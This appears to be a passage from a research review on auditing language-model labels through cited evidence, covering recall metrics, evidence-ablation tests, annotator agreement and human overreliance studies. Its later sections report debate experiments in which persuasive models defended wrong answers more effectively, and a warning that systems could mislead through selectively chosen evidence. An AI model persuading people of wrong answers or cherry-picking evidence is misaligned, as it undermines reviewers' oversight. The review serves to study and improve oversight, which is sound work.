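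MultiRC and Evidence Inference are better tests because annotators marked evidence in them regardless of the correct label. The differences are 0.12 and 0.24, and the larger one is based on only 20 wrong labels after the loss of 121 articles. Flawed quotations therefore seem to be associated with wrong labels, but the connection is much weaker than it appears from the SciFact and WikiAttack figures.

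Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting scores separately for each correct label, or by using other data. HealthVer, another dataset of health claims, pairs its "not enough information" claims with inconclusive evidence rather than none, so a model that wrongly answers "supported" could have misread an actual passage.

### Accuracy and evidence across systems

Nayakanti and colleagues tested whether choosing the most accurate model also yields good evidence. They used ContractNLI, which pairs every contract with the same 17 statements. The model decides whether the contract entails, contradicts or doesn't mention each statement. The test set has 2,091 contract-statement pairs. The researchers scored evidence only on the 1,188 pairs where annotators had marked some, so no system could earn a perfect score by quoting nothing.

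| System | Accuracy | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained for the task | 0.747 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.771 | 0.594 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.786 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on its own selected answers | 0.797 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.808 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on correct labels only | 0.896 | 0.564 |

GPT-5.2 was the most accurate system that hadn't been trained for the task, but its evidence scored no better than that of a small untrained model. Gemma had the best evidence but ranked fourth in accuracy. Nayakanti and colleagues reasonably conclude that anyone who needs reviewable evidence shouldn't choose a model on accuracy alone.

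This doesn't contradict Elbakian and Carton, who compared right and wrong labels from the same model. GPT-5.2's quotes could be worse than Gemma's overall and still be much worse when its label is wrong than when its label is right. Nayakanti and colleagues don't report evidence scores separately for right and wrong labels, so a reviewer can't use their study to decide whether to distrust a particular label with bad evidence.

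The most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table, where the training examples contained correct labels but no quotations, yet the model's evidence F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.564. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that the model's label determines whether it quotes evidence. A model that answers "not mentioned" quotes nothing, and that answer is always wrong on the pairs where they scored evidence. Correcting the label would let the model quote passages it could already find.

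Their figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. On the scored pairs, the trained model quoted something 93.4% of the time, down from 96.5% before training, so it can't have improved by quoting more often. It also got only about 36 more labels right on those pairs, because most of its accuracy gain came from pairs with no marked evidence. The scored pairs average two marked passages each, so 36 corrected labels would account for at most about 73 extra passages. The model found 154 more than before, so it must also have quoted better on many pairs where its label hadn't changed.

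The difference between labels and evidence is clearer in the other trained version of Qwen, whose evidence improved while its labels got slightly worse. Nayakanti and colleagues trained it on answers that it and Gemma had generated. They kept only answers with the correct label and preferred those whose quotations they could find in the contract. After training, it got nine more labels wrong on the scored pairs but found 143 more of the marked passages. All these results come from one collection of contracts and one training run for each method, so the small differences in the table may not hold elsewhere.

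### Words that count against the label

Free-text explanations may also mention different words when the label is right than when it is wrong. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 label film reviews as positive or negative, news articles by topic, and short descriptions by type, such as album or company. A much simpler classifier, which gives every word a weight for or against each label, then listed the relevant words for each text. In a review labelled positive, "superb" might count for the label and "tedious" against it. Patil took up to five words on each side and measured how many appeared in DeepSeek's explanation.

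| Task | Accuracy | Words for the label: right / wrong predictions | Words against it: right / wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of thing | 96.9% | 52% / 30% | 12% / 21% |
| News topics | 84.7% | 53% / 47% | 15% / 25% |
| Film reviews | 96.5% | 28% / 21% | 13% / 20% |

In all three tasks, explanations of wrong predictions mentioned fewer words supporting the label and more words contradicting it. Patil calls this support-contra asymmetry. It holds for two types of simple classifier and for lists of three, five or seven words.

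The differences are too small to help much in judging a single explanation. If five words count against a film review's label, the explanation would mention 0.65 of them on average when the prediction was right and 0.99 when it was wrong. Because 96.5% of the predictions were right, someone who rechecked every prediction whose explanation mentioned such a word would mostly be rechecking correct ones.

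It is also unclear what the asymmetry means, because Patil defines a word that counts against the label as one that counts against DeepSeek's label in one part of the paper and against the simple classifier's label in another. Under the first definition, DeepSeek's explanations of wrong labels mention words that undermine those labels, which an attentive reader might notice. Under the second, the result is less interesting. When the two models' labels differ, words against the classifier's label may well be words for DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's explanation may simply support its own label. The warning sign would then be the difference between the labels, which an auditor could find without reading any explanations.

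Some evidence suggests that a wrong label can spoil an explanation. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), researchers gave a model the label and asked it to write the reasons. In one example with a wrong label, the model misread the text and gave redundant, chaotic reasons. But the researchers had supplied that label. A model that chooses a wrong label itself has usually misread something already, and it may find a quotation that fits the misreading well.

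### Measuring the signal on one's own decisions

An auditor cannot safely apply a rate from any of these results to her own system. Elbakian and Carton suggest that future work develop a way to tell which datasets suit this kind of checking. Ye and Durrett's balanced test set is a good starting point.

The auditor needs a sample of decisions whose correct labels she knows from full review. She also needs to add extra decisions that the model got wrong, because at 95% accuracy a random sample of 200 would contain only about 10. Reviewers who don't know which labels are right then judge whether the evidence supports the model's label. The share of wrong labels with flawed evidence estimates how many errors the check would catch, and the share of right labels with flawed evidence estimates its false alarm rate. She can then apply both rates to the accuracy she expects in use, as in the calculation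 for 1,000 decisions.

She should do this separately for each label the model gives, because the labels "no information" and "keep" usually come with no quotation to judge. Outputs with invented quotations also need their own row, since their error rate may be very different from that of outputs with real but irrelevant quotations.

Estimating the false-alarm rate requires the larger sample. If none of 150 right labels has flawed evidence, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 decisions include 950 right labels, so that would mean up to 19 false alarms.

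## Tracing a wrong label to missing, extra or misread evidence

An auditor who knows how often a model is wrong still has to find out why before she can fix it. A model that overlooked the decisive sentence needs a better search, while one that quoted the sentence and misunderstood it may need a clearer decision rule. Elbakian and Carton tried to separate these causes by giving the model each item several times with different evidence:

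1. Ask for quotations and a label as usual, and measure evidence recall against the human-marked passages.
2. Ask for the label again, with the marked passages supplied alongside the document.
3. Ask once more, with the marked passages deleted from the document.

If the label becomes right in step 2, the model was able to use the evidence once someone pointed to it. If the label is right in step 3, the model didn't need the marked passages.

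One SciFact claim is that gene expression barely varies across genetically identical cells. GPT-4 missed the one sentence marked as evidence, so its recall was zero, but it gave the right label when it saw only that sentence. It could therefore interpret the evidence, and its wrong label probably came from failing to pick that sentence out of the abstract.

Elbakian and Carton don't report GPT-4's answer to this item with the sentence deleted, and that answer would be hard to interpret. The abstract comes from *Memory and modularity in cell-fate decision making* (Norman, Lord and colleagues, 2013), a study of bacteria that switch between swimming alone and forming chains. Six sentences would remain after the deletion. One describes cells under constant conditions making a "stochastic decision" between the two states, which a reader could take as evidence against the claim. But the fact that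 the cells are genetically identical would be missing, so "no information" would also be reasonable. If GPT-4 answered "contradicted", it might have used the remaining sentences or information about cells from its training.

Over all the items, GPT-4 gave the following percentages of correct labels.

| Dataset | Original run, evidence first | Marked evidence supplied with document | Marked evidence alone | Marked evidence deleted |
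|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 86.1 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 66.3 |
| SciFact | 83.3 | 94.7 | 90.7 | 63.3 |
| WikiAttack | 74.3 | 81.3 | 91.7 | 53.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 88.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 72.1 |
| HealthFC | 78.3 | 94.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 |

Supplying the evidence helped most on HealthFC, where GPT-4 performed best when it also had the rest of the document. It helped little on MultiRC, so finding the evidence was probably not the main difficulty there.

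### Four kinds of error

Elbakian and Carton sort wrong labels by the recall of the original quotations and by whether supplying the marked evidence corrects the label.

| Recall in the original run | Label with marked evidence supplied | Their reading | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Right | The model didn't retrieve the evidence | Search the document in a separate step, or in smaller pieces |
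| High | Right | Extra evidence confounded the model | Say in the prompt which passages don't count |
| High | Wrong | The model found the evidence but misread it | Clarify the decision rule, or have a person read the passage |
| Low | Wrong | Unexplained | Review the whole case |

They consider misreading easier to correct than missing evidence. That is true for a human reviewer, who has the decisive passage in front of her. It is less clear for the model, because it repeated these errors after someone gave it the passage.

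Elbakian and Carton's test can't establish the "confounding" explanation, that extra passages misled the model. When they supplied the marked passages, the rest of the document was still in the prompt, including any such extra passages. A corrected label therefore shows only that pointing to the right passages helped. To show that the extra passages caused the error, one would have to delete them, leave everything else in place, and see whether the label changed.

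Some labels may also have changed by chance. GPT-4 ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes its output partly random, so the same prompt can produce different labels. An auditor should therefore repeat the original prompt a few times before looking for the cause of an error.

GPT-4's wrong labels fell into the four groups as follows. One of its 20 errors on Evidence Inference is missing from the published counts.

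| Dataset | Not retrieved | Confounding evidence | Misread | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 5 | 9 | 17 | 10 | 41 |
| SciFact | 5 | 30 | 8 | 7 | 50 |
| WikiAttack | 0 | 26 | 46 | 5 | 77 |
| Evidence Inference | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 19 |
| HealthFC | 40 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 55 |

On these figures, most of GPT-4's errors came from extra evidence on SciFact (30 of 50), misreading on WikiAttack (46 of 77) and retrieval on HealthFC (40 of 55). Gemini 1.5 Pro's results were less clear-cut. Its WikiAttack errors split almost evenly between confounding evidence and misreading, and its HealthFC errors included 24 retrieval failures and 19 unexplained errors.

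### High recall when there was nothing to find

Recall seems to count as perfect when the annotators marked no evidence, so the SciFact and WikiAttack counts are probably misleading. About 32 of GPT-4's 50 wrong SciFact labels probably belong to abstracts without marked evidence, which is close to the 30 errors that Elbakian and Carton attribute to confounding evidence. In those cases GPT-4 quoted something irrelevant from an abstract that had no evidence, rather than finding the right evidence and then getting distracted. "Supplying the marked evidence" would then mean supplying nothing, and the blank might lead the model to answer "no information".

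WikiAttack has the same problem. GPT-4's evidence F1 averaged 0.85 when its label was right but 0.15 when its label was wrong. If it also scored 0.85 on each wrongly labeled comment where it found a marked attack, it found one in only about 14 of the 77. At least 32 of the 46 "misread" comments would then have had no marked passage to misread. Most were probably harmless comments that GPT-4 mistook for attacks. This would also explain why GPT-4 did so well on WikiAttack when given only the marked evidence, since an empty input is easy to label as harmless.

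The 40 retrieval failures on HealthFC are more trustworthy, because a model can have low recall only if there was marked evidence to miss.

Elbakian and Carton don't state the cut-off between low and high recall, but their averages narrow it down. GPT-4's 55 wrong HealthFC labels had an average recall of 0.29, and 11 of them count as high. Even if those 11 had perfect recall, the other 44 would average about 0.11, so the cut-off must be above that. A similar calculation for right labels puts it below about 0.82. A cut-off of 0.5 would fit, as would many other values. If a model quotes one of two marked sentences, its recall is 0.5, and the cut-off could determine whether the error counts as a retrieval failure or a case of confounding evidence.

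### When the model misses the marked passages

Low recall is a poor sign that the label is wrong. If Elbakian and Carton used the same cut-off throughout, 369 of GPT-4's outputs across the five datasets had low recall. Of those, 282 (76%) had the right label, compared with 82% of all its scored outputs.

Elbakian and Carton then asked why GPT-4 had missed the marked evidence. For all the outputs with low recall, whether the label was right or wrong, they compared the results when the marked passages were supplied and when they were deleted.

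| Dataset | Outputs with low recall | Right in both runs | Right only with marked evidence supplied | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 87 | 52 | 19 | 16 |
| SciFact | 67 | 34 | 25 | 8 |
| WikiAttack | 15 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Evidence Inference | 50 | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| HealthFC | 150 | 97 | 45 | 8 |

GPT-4 was right in both runs for 97 of the 150 HealthFC outputs and 38 of the 50 Evidence Inference outputs. Elbakian and Carton conclude that models mostly miss marked evidence when the document contains other evidence they can use. That would hardly be a fault, just as it was not a fault to quote the unmarked insult in the comment that contained two insults.

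But without the marked passages, GPT-4 was about as accurate on the items where it had originally missed them as it was on all items. On HealthFC, it was right for 69% of the outputs with low recall and 68% of all items. The figures were 76% and 72% on Evidence Inference, and 64% and 66% on MultiRC. So there is little reason to think that GPT-4 missed the marked passages because it had alternatives.

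A right label after the deletion doesn't prove that other evidence existed. GPT-4 may have learned the answer in training, as it easily could for a common health claim, or it may have picked the label at random, which would be right a third of the time with three possible labels. To check whether other evidence existed, a person would have to read what the model quotes after the deletion.

### Removing the model's own evidence over several rounds

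*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a model by deleting the sentences it cites rather than sentences that people marked as evidence, so an auditor can use the procedure without marking any evidence. The model receives a claim and a document, and returns a label and the sentences that justify it. A program deletes those sentences and asks again, then deletes whatever the model cites next, for four rounds in total. Once no evidence is left, the model should answer "not enough information".

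All the claims in the test had evidence for or against them, so accuracy against the original label should fall to zero. If *a*₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and *a*ᵣ the accuracy after *r* rounds, the three measures are

- immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀,
- end-state retention = 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀,
- ideal offset = 1 − (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)/4.

Higher is better for all three. The name "end-state retention" is therefore confusing, because a model that retains none of its accuracy gets the top score. Ideal offset also favours models that were often wrong to begin with, since it doesn't divide by *a*₀.

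The table shows the first two measures as the share of original accuracy each model kept. FEVER is a large collection of claims checked against Wikipedia.

| Model | FEVER: kept after one round | FEVER: after four | SciFact: after one | SciFact: after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% | 52% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% | 5% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% | 24% | 2% |

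The falls mostly reflect models that stopped committing themselves, because direct switches between "support" and "refute" occurred in under 3% of cases.

When a model keeps its label after the evidence is deleted, Deng and colleagues attribute the label to knowledge from training. In one example, the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the program deletes the sentence containing this information, the model keeps its label and cites another sentence that doesn't justify it. Many models can presumably identify where Queen formed without the article.

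Knowledge from training probably explains less of the accuracy that remains after the first round of deletion than after the last. GPT-4o-mini's citations covered only 70% of the marked evidence on FEVER, so the first deletion often left real evidence in place. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its accuracy after one round but almost none after four, which is consistent with it relying on spare evidence until that was deleted too. Labels based on memory should survive every round, as some seem to on FEVER, where the facts are better known. A short abstract may also have little text left after four rounds, which would make any model less likely to reach a verdict. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence makes it hard to separate the two explanations.

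The REAL method trains Llama to abstain when its evidence is removed. It shows the model each training claim twice, once with the full document, where the model learns to give the correct label and evidence, and once with the evidence deleted, where it learns to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. The trained model kept only 1% of its accuracy on FEVER after one round and 8% on SciFact.

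Ordinary fine-tuning had the opposite effect. The model became 96% accurate on FEVER but kept 89% of that accuracy when the evidence it cited was removed. Its training examples included no claims with the answer "not enough information", so it had no reason to learn to abstain, and the accuracy it kept may have little to do with memory. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims, REAL's labels were 74.9% accurate, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

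REAL needed more complete evidence than the annotators had marked, because a document with only the marked sentences deleted might still contain evidence, which the model would learn to ignore. Deng and colleagues had three language models look for further evidence and kept the sentences that most of them chose. Without this step, the share of SciFact claims for which the model gave the correct label and cited at least one marked sentence fell from 84.9% to 67.4%.

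### How far people agree on the evidence

A document often contains more than one good justification for its label. In *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), SciFact's annotators marked every minimal set of sentences that justified the label. Of the 995 claim-abstract pairs with evidence, 443 had at least two such sets. If an abstract has three one-sentence sets, a model that quotes one of them has justified its label, but its recall is only 0.33. SciFact's scoring avoids this penalty for whole abstracts by counting the evidence as sufficient if the quotations include at least one complete set. An auditor with similar annotations should do the same.

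People who agree on the label may still choose different evidence. *MultiVerS* (2021) compared two annotators on 151 SciFact pairs and found that existing systems matched the marked sentences better than a second person did, but were still below human agreement on the labels. In a trial batch for *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), two annotators searched for evidence themselves. They agreed on every verdict, but when both judged a claim supported, they used the same document only 29% of the time. The batch had only ten claims, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

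Agreement can be even lower in long documents. For *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two experts marked the relevant text in 40 court cases averaging 2,764 words. Their agreement, on a scale like kappa's, was at most 0.6 for all 76 pairings of a case with an allegation, and at most 0.4 for 63 of them. One expert marked an average of 485 words per pairing, and the other marked 373.

Some of this disagreement may be about the reason for the label rather than the words that express it. The two annotators for *LiTEx* (2025) received the label and a written explanation and highlighted the words that supported it. Their highlights overlapped by 0.889 (the words both chose, divided by the words either chose). The overlap with the dataset's original highlights was only 0.659 for one annotator and 0.712 for the other.

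The way researchers combine different people's marks can also remove evidence. WikiAttack's marks come from *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), for which about four students read each comment and a majority vote decided which words to keep. Agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.53 on whole comments and 0.41 on words. If a comment contains two insults and each student marks only one, a majority vote can drop either insult, or both. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) describes two alternatives for hate speech: keep every word that anyone marked, or weight each word by how many people marked it. For an audit, keeping every marked word is probably safer, as long as nobody expects the model to quote all of them.

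People can also agree on the evidence and disagree about the label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes an annotator who judged whether a scene was in Colorado, once from text and once from a picture. Both times, the annotator reasoned that nothing established the location. The annotator chose "neutral" the first time, because the scene could be in Colorado, and "contradiction" the second, because there was no evidence that it was. If a model made the same switch, the problem would be a labeling rule that doesn't cover absent evidence, although it would look like misreading.

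More expertise doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts judged the same five medical claims against the same evidence, and their agreement stayed low after several rounds of improvements to the task. But the experts made only 25 judgments. In 20 of them they found no abstract relevant, and agreement scores are often low when one answer dominates.

### Choosing what to fix

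Before tracing an error, the auditor should have a second person confirm that the label is wrong, and should rerun the same prompt to check that the model repeats it. She can then use the following table.

| Finding | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model cites an unmarked passage that supports the correct label | The document has redundant evidence | Accept the citation and add the passage to the marks |
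| The model cites something from a document that has no evidence | It mistakes related text for evidence | Add examples to the prompt where the right answer is "no information" |
| The model misses the evidence, and supplying it corrects the label | Failed retrieval | Search long documents in parts |
| The model cites the evidence and other passages, and deleting the others corrects the label | Confounding evidence | State in the rule why those passages don't count |
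| The model repeats the error with the decisive passage supplied | Misreading, or an unclear rule | Ask two people to apply the rule to the passage; if they disagree, rewrite the rule |
| The label survives repeated deletion, and the later citations don't support it | Outside knowledge, or reluctance to abstain | Tell the model to abstain without evidence, then repeat the test |

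## What people do when they are shown the evidence

Checking a model's label against its cited evidence depends on someone opening the evidence, reading it and being willing to overrule the model. Researchers have measured how often people do this, mostly with crowdworkers and students answering factual questions. They report three outcomes, and one can improve while another gets worse: accuracy (the share of people's final decisions that are right), overreliance (accepting the model's wrong answers) and the time people take.

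### Highlights made checking faster but less critical

*HoT* (2025) describes a prompt that makes a model repeat the question, mark its key facts, and mark the same facts where the answer uses them. To test whether the marks help people check answers, the researchers recruited 63 students. Each student judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with at most two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw the marked facts highlighted, and the other saw the same answers without highlights.

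Students with highlights took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 in the other group. They accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% in the other group, but recognised only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72%. Individual students varied a lot. If the two groups were about the same size, the gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the loss on wrong ones probably isn't.

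*HoT* argues that highlights should still improve accuracy in practice, because models are right much more than half the time. The next table applies the students' rates to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 50 | 27 | 36 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 950 | 147 | 201 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 830 | 785 |
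| Hours of checking | 13 | 17 |

The highlights improve accuracy here and save four hours. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make 950 correct decisions almost instantly and catch no errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an audit meant to find rare errors.

### Explanations and links to sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a free-text explanation from the effect of links to sources. The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

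| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Minutes spent when Theta was right | Minutes spent when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, which is what an auditor wants. But when people saw both an explanation and the sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

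The rates of agreement with wrong answers are very high because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so many participants would have believed the wrong answer anyway. The differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

Participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. Clicking roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for those without links.

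Even after clicking a source, people usually stayed with the wrong answer, although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. Because so few people clicked, nearly half of the improvement on wrong answers came from cases where nobody opened a source. The links may have made people more careful just by being there. The people who clicked may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the experiment can't show how much they gained from reading.

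Being watched seems to change this behaviour. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people talked through their reasoning on a video call while using ChatGPT. When they had sources, they checked them in 64% of cases. A reviewer who knows that a colleague is observing her may therefore seem much more diligent than she usually is.

### When the explanation contradicts itself

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The explanation for the Brazil question gave the answer as yes, then listed Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't.

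Visible contradictions therefore reduced overreliance, but mainly by offsetting the increase that explanations cause. Without any explanation, participants agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time, close to the rate when they saw contradictory explanations. Kim and colleagues also relied on contradictions that occurred naturally in the explanations for three questions, and those questions may have been easier.

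An auditor can still use the result. A quotation that plainly conflicts with the label is the same kind of contradiction, and it should be easiest to notice when the two are side by side.

### Evidence in the same window

People read far more of the evidence when they didn't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false. The same screen had two evidence documents in boxes that opened with one click. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

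One group of participants read an explanation of each verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a control group read only a sentence restating the verdict and its certainty. The system's verdict was wrong for half of the claims. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research".

Participants accepted 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. They accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% with neither explanation. The experiment had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed a small one.

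The explanations led people to read less. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Participants said they had based their decision on the evidence in 67.8% of cases, more often than on anything else. Explanations came second, at 51.8%.

These results are more encouraging than those for Theta, where adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the sources' benefit. Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations did less harm because they referred to specific parts of the evidence, which made mistakes easier to spot. One participant reported finding errors in the AI's logic this way. People may also have relied less on the explanations because the documents were so easy to open.

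The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every participant had it. A participant who chose "do more research" may also just have been unsure, without recognising an error. If reviewers behaved like this with a system that is right 95% of the time, then in every 1,000 verdicts they would stop 32 of the 50 wrong ones but also hold up about 252 of the 950 right ones.

In the first trial sessions of their study, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether the claim was true, and participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they changed the question. For an auditor, who wants an independent judgment of the evidence, it would have been better for participants to keep reading the documents and ignoring the AI.

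The documents didn't name their sources, so participants looked for other signs of reliability, and some treated statistics as one. Readers may therefore trust a passage full of numbers more than they should. Participants who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), so they may be more likely to accept an error without checking for it.

### Leaving out the verdict

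Fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues help explain which part of an AI's output causes overreliance. Their assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and different groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. Jain and colleagues concentrated on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. On these, its verdicts were 60.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% for people working without help.

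When people saw the search results and quotations but no reasoning or verdict, their accuracy rose to 73.3%. The gain came from sentences the assistant had judged correctly, where they improved from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had judged wrongly, they scored 64.0%, not significantly above the 61.5% scored by people without help.

Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The verdict alone didn't produce significant overreliance, but it did when shown with reasoning or a confidence score, presumably because these gave people a reason to believe it.

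The benefit of the quotations disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations now made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A professional reviewer is probably more like these practised raters than the beginners, so she may gain less from quotations than most published experiments suggest. Quotations might still help her reach the same decision sooner.

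### Why one-sided evidence misleads

In the experiments where evidence helped, people saw evidence that could contradict the AI. Kim and colleagues took their links from a search engine and their explanations from ChatGPT. Jain and colleagues showed people search results as well as the chosen quotations. A model that has to quote passages supporting its own label isn't required to quote any that contradict it.

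Suppose a clinical-trial article reports that a drug relieved pain after four weeks but not after twelve, and the decision rule uses the twelve-week result. A model that wrongly answers "effective" can quote the four-week result. The quotation is real and on topic, and a reader who doesn't look further can't tell that the article also reports no relief at twelve weeks.

In Ye and Durrett's test, a factual explanation was only weak evidence that an answer was right, because half of the wrong answers also had factual explanations. Supporting passages will likewise become weaker evidence that a label is right as models get better at finding convincing passages for wrong labels.

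In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a language model, the adviser, argue for one of two answers to a question about a story. Half of the time, they assigned it the wrong answer. A second model, the judge, chose an answer without being able to read the story. Selecting the adviser's arguments for persuasiveness helped it more when it was defending the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell. Training a model on human approval can similarly make its wrong answers harder to catch, because people approve of answers that convince them.

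Warren and colleagues also warn that a system could mislead people by choosing evidence selectively. Their participants were fairly alert to this, but they had only two documents to read, both on the screen. Someone checking a quotation from a sixty-page contract would find selective evidence much harder to spot.

### Quotations for both answers

An obvious remedy is to show the reader the best evidence for each answer. Khan and colleagues tested this with both people and models as judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, and each had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers over three rounds and could quote from the story. A program checked each quotation against the text and marked it as verified or unverified. The judges, who did not see the story, had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

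People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Those who questioned a single adviser were right 78% of the time, even though the adviser quoted evidence for only one answer, which was wrong half the time. Those who read a debate were right 88% of the time. With model judges, more persuasive debaters led to better decisions, while more persuasive single advisers led to worse ones. Debaters with the right answer had an advantage, which grew as the debaters became more skilled.

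The result is strong, but the setting favors debate. Only 21 people acted as judges, after training and a selection test, and they had no access to the story outside the debate. An auditor can read the document herself, so she has less need for two debaters to tell her what it says.

Debate has helped people less when they can look things up. Jain and colleagues tested a version of it with raters who, unlike the judges of the stories, could search the web. The raters saw two sets of evidence and reasoning, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This didn't cause overreliance, but it also didn't help when the assistant was right, and raters did significantly worse with it than with the plain quotations. They may have ignored both sides.

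In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 judged claims about the disease after a debate or after hearing from a single adviser. Debate led to higher accuracy overall than a single adviser did, mainly among people with mainstream views. Sceptics' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with a single adviser. The final scores don't differ significantly, and part of the gap existed before they read any arguments.

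Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life, and the debaters had no source text hidden from the judges. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

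The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. Participants chose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time, and the debate group began below that. If they had learnt only to doubt their first impression, and then guessed, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom were right after the debate. A group of that size could quite easily score 57.6% by guessing.

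A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate beat a single adviser when the judge couldn't see the source text. When the debaters had no extra information, debate wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

These experiments suggest that an auditor could ask the model for the strongest passage against its label as well as the passages for it. In the pain trial, that request should turn up the twelve-week result. A full debate over each label would take longer to read and would probably add little when she can check the surrounding text herself. None of the experiments tested this request on its own, so an auditor should try it on cases where she already knows the right label.

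### When showing evidence helped

The experiments point to several conditions, but some have much better support than others.

- **The evidence came without an argument for the answer.** Jain and colleagues found this directly, and Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced overreliance more when no explanation came with them. Warren and colleagues found no significant harm from explanations, so the kind of explanation may matter.
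- **The evidence could contradict the answer.** This was true of the sources, search results and documents in all three of those studies, but none of them compared such evidence with passages chosen only to support the answer.
- **The evidence was easy to open.** Only Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window. The contrast with the links that Kim's participants ignored is striking, but the two studies also differed in their tasks and instructions, and neither varied the placement of the evidence.
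- **The reader was new to the task.** The finding that quotations stop helping practised people rests on Jain and colleagues alone.
- **The reader saw quotations for both answers and couldn't read the document.** Khan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, and Carro and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result.

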